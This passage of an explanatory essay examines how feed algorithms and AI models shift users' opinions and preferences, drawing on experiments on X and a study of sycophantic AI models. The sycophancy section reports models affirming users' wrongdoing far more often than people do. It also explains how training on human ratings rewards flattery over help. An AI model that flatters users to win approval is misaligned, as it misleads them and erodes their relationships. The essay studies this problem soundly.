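All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved them only 0.02 in the same direction. The comparison for switching it off included three times as many people, so a reversal as large as the original shift would have been easy to detect. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

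The algorithm seems to have had its effect partly by changing which accounts people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organizations. People who were switched to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people they had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had never switched.

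This resembles the day-care fine in Haifa, where removing the fine did not restore the earlier behavior. But the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They inferred a lasting effect by switching it on for people who had chosen the chronological feed and off for people who had kept the default, and these groups may differ. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality, such as in the desire for control. The algorithm might never have had much effect on the people who kept the default, so switching it off would have had little to undo.

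Even if the effect lasts, people's preferences may not have become endogenous. People who still follow the activists are still reading them, so the influence is continuing. In an earlier experiment, leaving Facebook altogether reduced people's political polarization, as one would expect if continuing exposure sustains some of the effect.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one element of X's feed. The study appeared in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they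 loaded.

A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week either pushing hostile posts far down the feed or adding extra ones, while comparison groups kept their normal feed.

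| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that two points out of 100 equals about three years of the recent growth in hostility between American parties. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

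Surveys inside the feed also found less anger and sadness among people who saw fewer hostile posts, and more among those who saw more. These differences had disappeared by the survey the day after the experiment, but the differences in warmth towards the other party remained. Nobody measured warmth after that, so those differences may have faded too. The moods look state-dependent, but the study can't show whether the warmth was.

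In the 2024 version of the study, reordering the feed had no statistically significant effect on how often people liked or shared posts or how long they spent on X. A company watching only those figures would have missed the change in how its users felt about each other. But the engagement estimates were imprecise. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2 percent of posts, compared with 5.0 percent in the comparison group. That is a drop of about a sixth, which would matter to the company if it is real.

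The two studies of X can both be right because they tested different changes. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed, which can also contain plenty of hostile posts, and found that the algorithm had no effect on hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility appeared in the feed. Their result shows that ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents, whether or not X's algorithm made those feelings worse in 2023.

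### Assistants that take the user's side

The experiments on X measured political opinions and feelings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people's willingness to apologize and repair a relationship, which is closer to the social preferences that concern Bowles. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much.

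The researchers first tested 11 AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behavior. The models approved of what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the forum had decided that every poster was. The models still took the poster's side in 51 percent of them. Newer models may behave differently.

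Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared the effects of replies that approved of the user's behavior with those of replies that criticized it. In the first two, participants read a reply while imagining that they were in a conflict where most people would blame them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The table shows how the flattering replies changed people's answers compared with the critical ones:

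| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI made a detectable difference to these judgments. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who had received flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received critical ones.

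The experiments had no neutral reply as a baseline, so some of the gap could come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than flattery making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, but a group that received no reply would have helped separate these two effects. Less willingness to apologize is also not always bad. Most people would blame the participant in the imagined conflicts, but some participants may have been right in the real ones. The researchers asked about intentions straight after a single exchange, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts a day or builds up over months of use.

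People also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return. A developer who trains an assistant on such ratings will therefore tend to get more flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it. Carroll and colleagues regard the standard way of training assistants on human ratings as close to their "final reward" objective. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that wins them over can score as well as one that helps them.

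### What OpenAI's rules say about agency

Some developers publish rules for how their models should treat users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the company's rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This aim differs from winning approval, because a user may love a flattering answer that leaves them less able to see the other side of a quarrel.

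OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, but intentions can change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Either refusing or ordering could be faithful to her intent, and either could support her agency. OpenAI's new rules also explain how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what a user wants. If the assistant soothed Alice's worries about her health in those conversations, the wishes it recorded partly reflect its own influence.

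The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new rules similar to the old ones. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases. Alice's second request is a difficult case. A published rule also shows only what a company is aiming for. Someone would have to run experiments on users to find out whether a model trained under that rule leaves them better able to choose for themselves.

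### Lessons for choosing what a system maximizes

Users' liking for a system does not prove that it benefits them. Carroll and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a system can earn approval by changing the person who gives it. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred replies that made them less willing to make amends. People who learn to enjoy a language or an instrument have also changed, and their enjoyment counts for something, so not every acquired taste is suspect. But a company needs some reason besides the user's approval to think a change is good, such as the user having asked for it beforehand.

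A second lesson is to measure what people care about as well as what they do. Cheng and colleagues similarly urge developers to look past short-term satisfaction to long-term social outcomes. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows why measuring behavior alone is not enough, because feelings changed without a clear change in the usual measures of engagement.

However, a company should be careful about training a system to maximize the new measure. If the reward is a survey answer about how well users' lives are going, the system can earn it by changing how users answer. It is safer to use the survey to check a system trained for something else, although a company that keeps adjusting the system until the survey results look good is in effect optimizing it for the survey again.

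The other two lessons are mainly analogies with trials of public policy. One is to keep a comparison group of people who are not exposed to the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to a world without the system, and the experiments on X used comparison groups, but none of these researchers proposes that companies keep such a group permanently. Keeping one would be the only direct way to estimate what users would have wanted without the system, an estimate that the natural-shifts objective and some penalties require.

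Comparison groups are harder to keep separate online than in a town's neighborhoods. A user on the old feed still sees posts written by people on the new one, so the comparison tends to understate the new feed's effect. A company could reduce this problem by assigning whole groups of connected users to the same feed.

The last lesson is to test which effects remain after the system is withdrawn. Piccardi and colleagues call for research on whether the effects they found persist. The idea that a company should make such a test part of its decision to adopt a new objective comes by analogy from the trials of payments. A platform could give some users a new feed for three months, then return half of them to the old one. It could also ask a random half of the returned users to let it undo the changes in which accounts they follow. If opinions recovered only in that half, the followed accounts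 had been sustaining the effect. If they recovered in neither half, the feed would probably have changed something in the users themselves. A company could learn this more safely from 2,000 willing participants than from its whole user base.

### Where the comparison with public policy breaks down

A feed usually affects people through what they read and whom they follow, not through rewards or fines. The experiments on X are therefore evidence that a policy can change the people subject to it, but not that incentives crowd out social preferences. Cheng and colleagues did measure a social motive, but they studied flattery, which is not an incentive in this sense either. The argument still applies because designers make the same mistake, though the psychology may be quite different.

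Companies also have different aims from the planner in the models of subsidies, who wants citizens to be better off and would correct the policy after learning about crowding out. A company earns money from attention and subscriptions, so it may not want to correct a change in users' preferences that increases them. Carroll and colleagues note that the problems they describe arise even for a designer who cares only about users, and that commercial pressure makes them worse. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will reduce flattery, since customers prefer it, and suggest that regulators require tests before a model's release.

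Unlike most subsidies, a feed is different for every user, so its average effect can hide large changes in opposite directions. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that the shift in opinions came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, though their sample was too small to be sure. Personalization also weakens Bowles's remedy of explaining an incentive publicly, because users cannot discuss a message that only one of them has seen. But a platform can ask each user what they would like to become more interested in, which isn't possible with a tax.

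The changes can also happen much faster than the shifts between generations in Hwang and Bowles's model of civic values. X's algorithm shifted opinions within seven weeks, and a single conversation affected how willing people were to apologize. Platforms can alter their algorithms without telling anyone, even during an outside researcher's experiment. One advantage of speed is that a company can test a change in weeks and reverse it in a day, although it can't undo the effects the change has already had on users.

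Finally, users cannot vote on how the feed works. They can leave, or choose a chronological feed where the platform offers one, as about a quarter of the participants on X had done. But leaving changes nothing for those who stay, and the person who leaves loses touch with them. The people whose wants have changed the most may also be the least likely to leave, like the user who has seen only B and has no complaint about the feed by the twentieth session.
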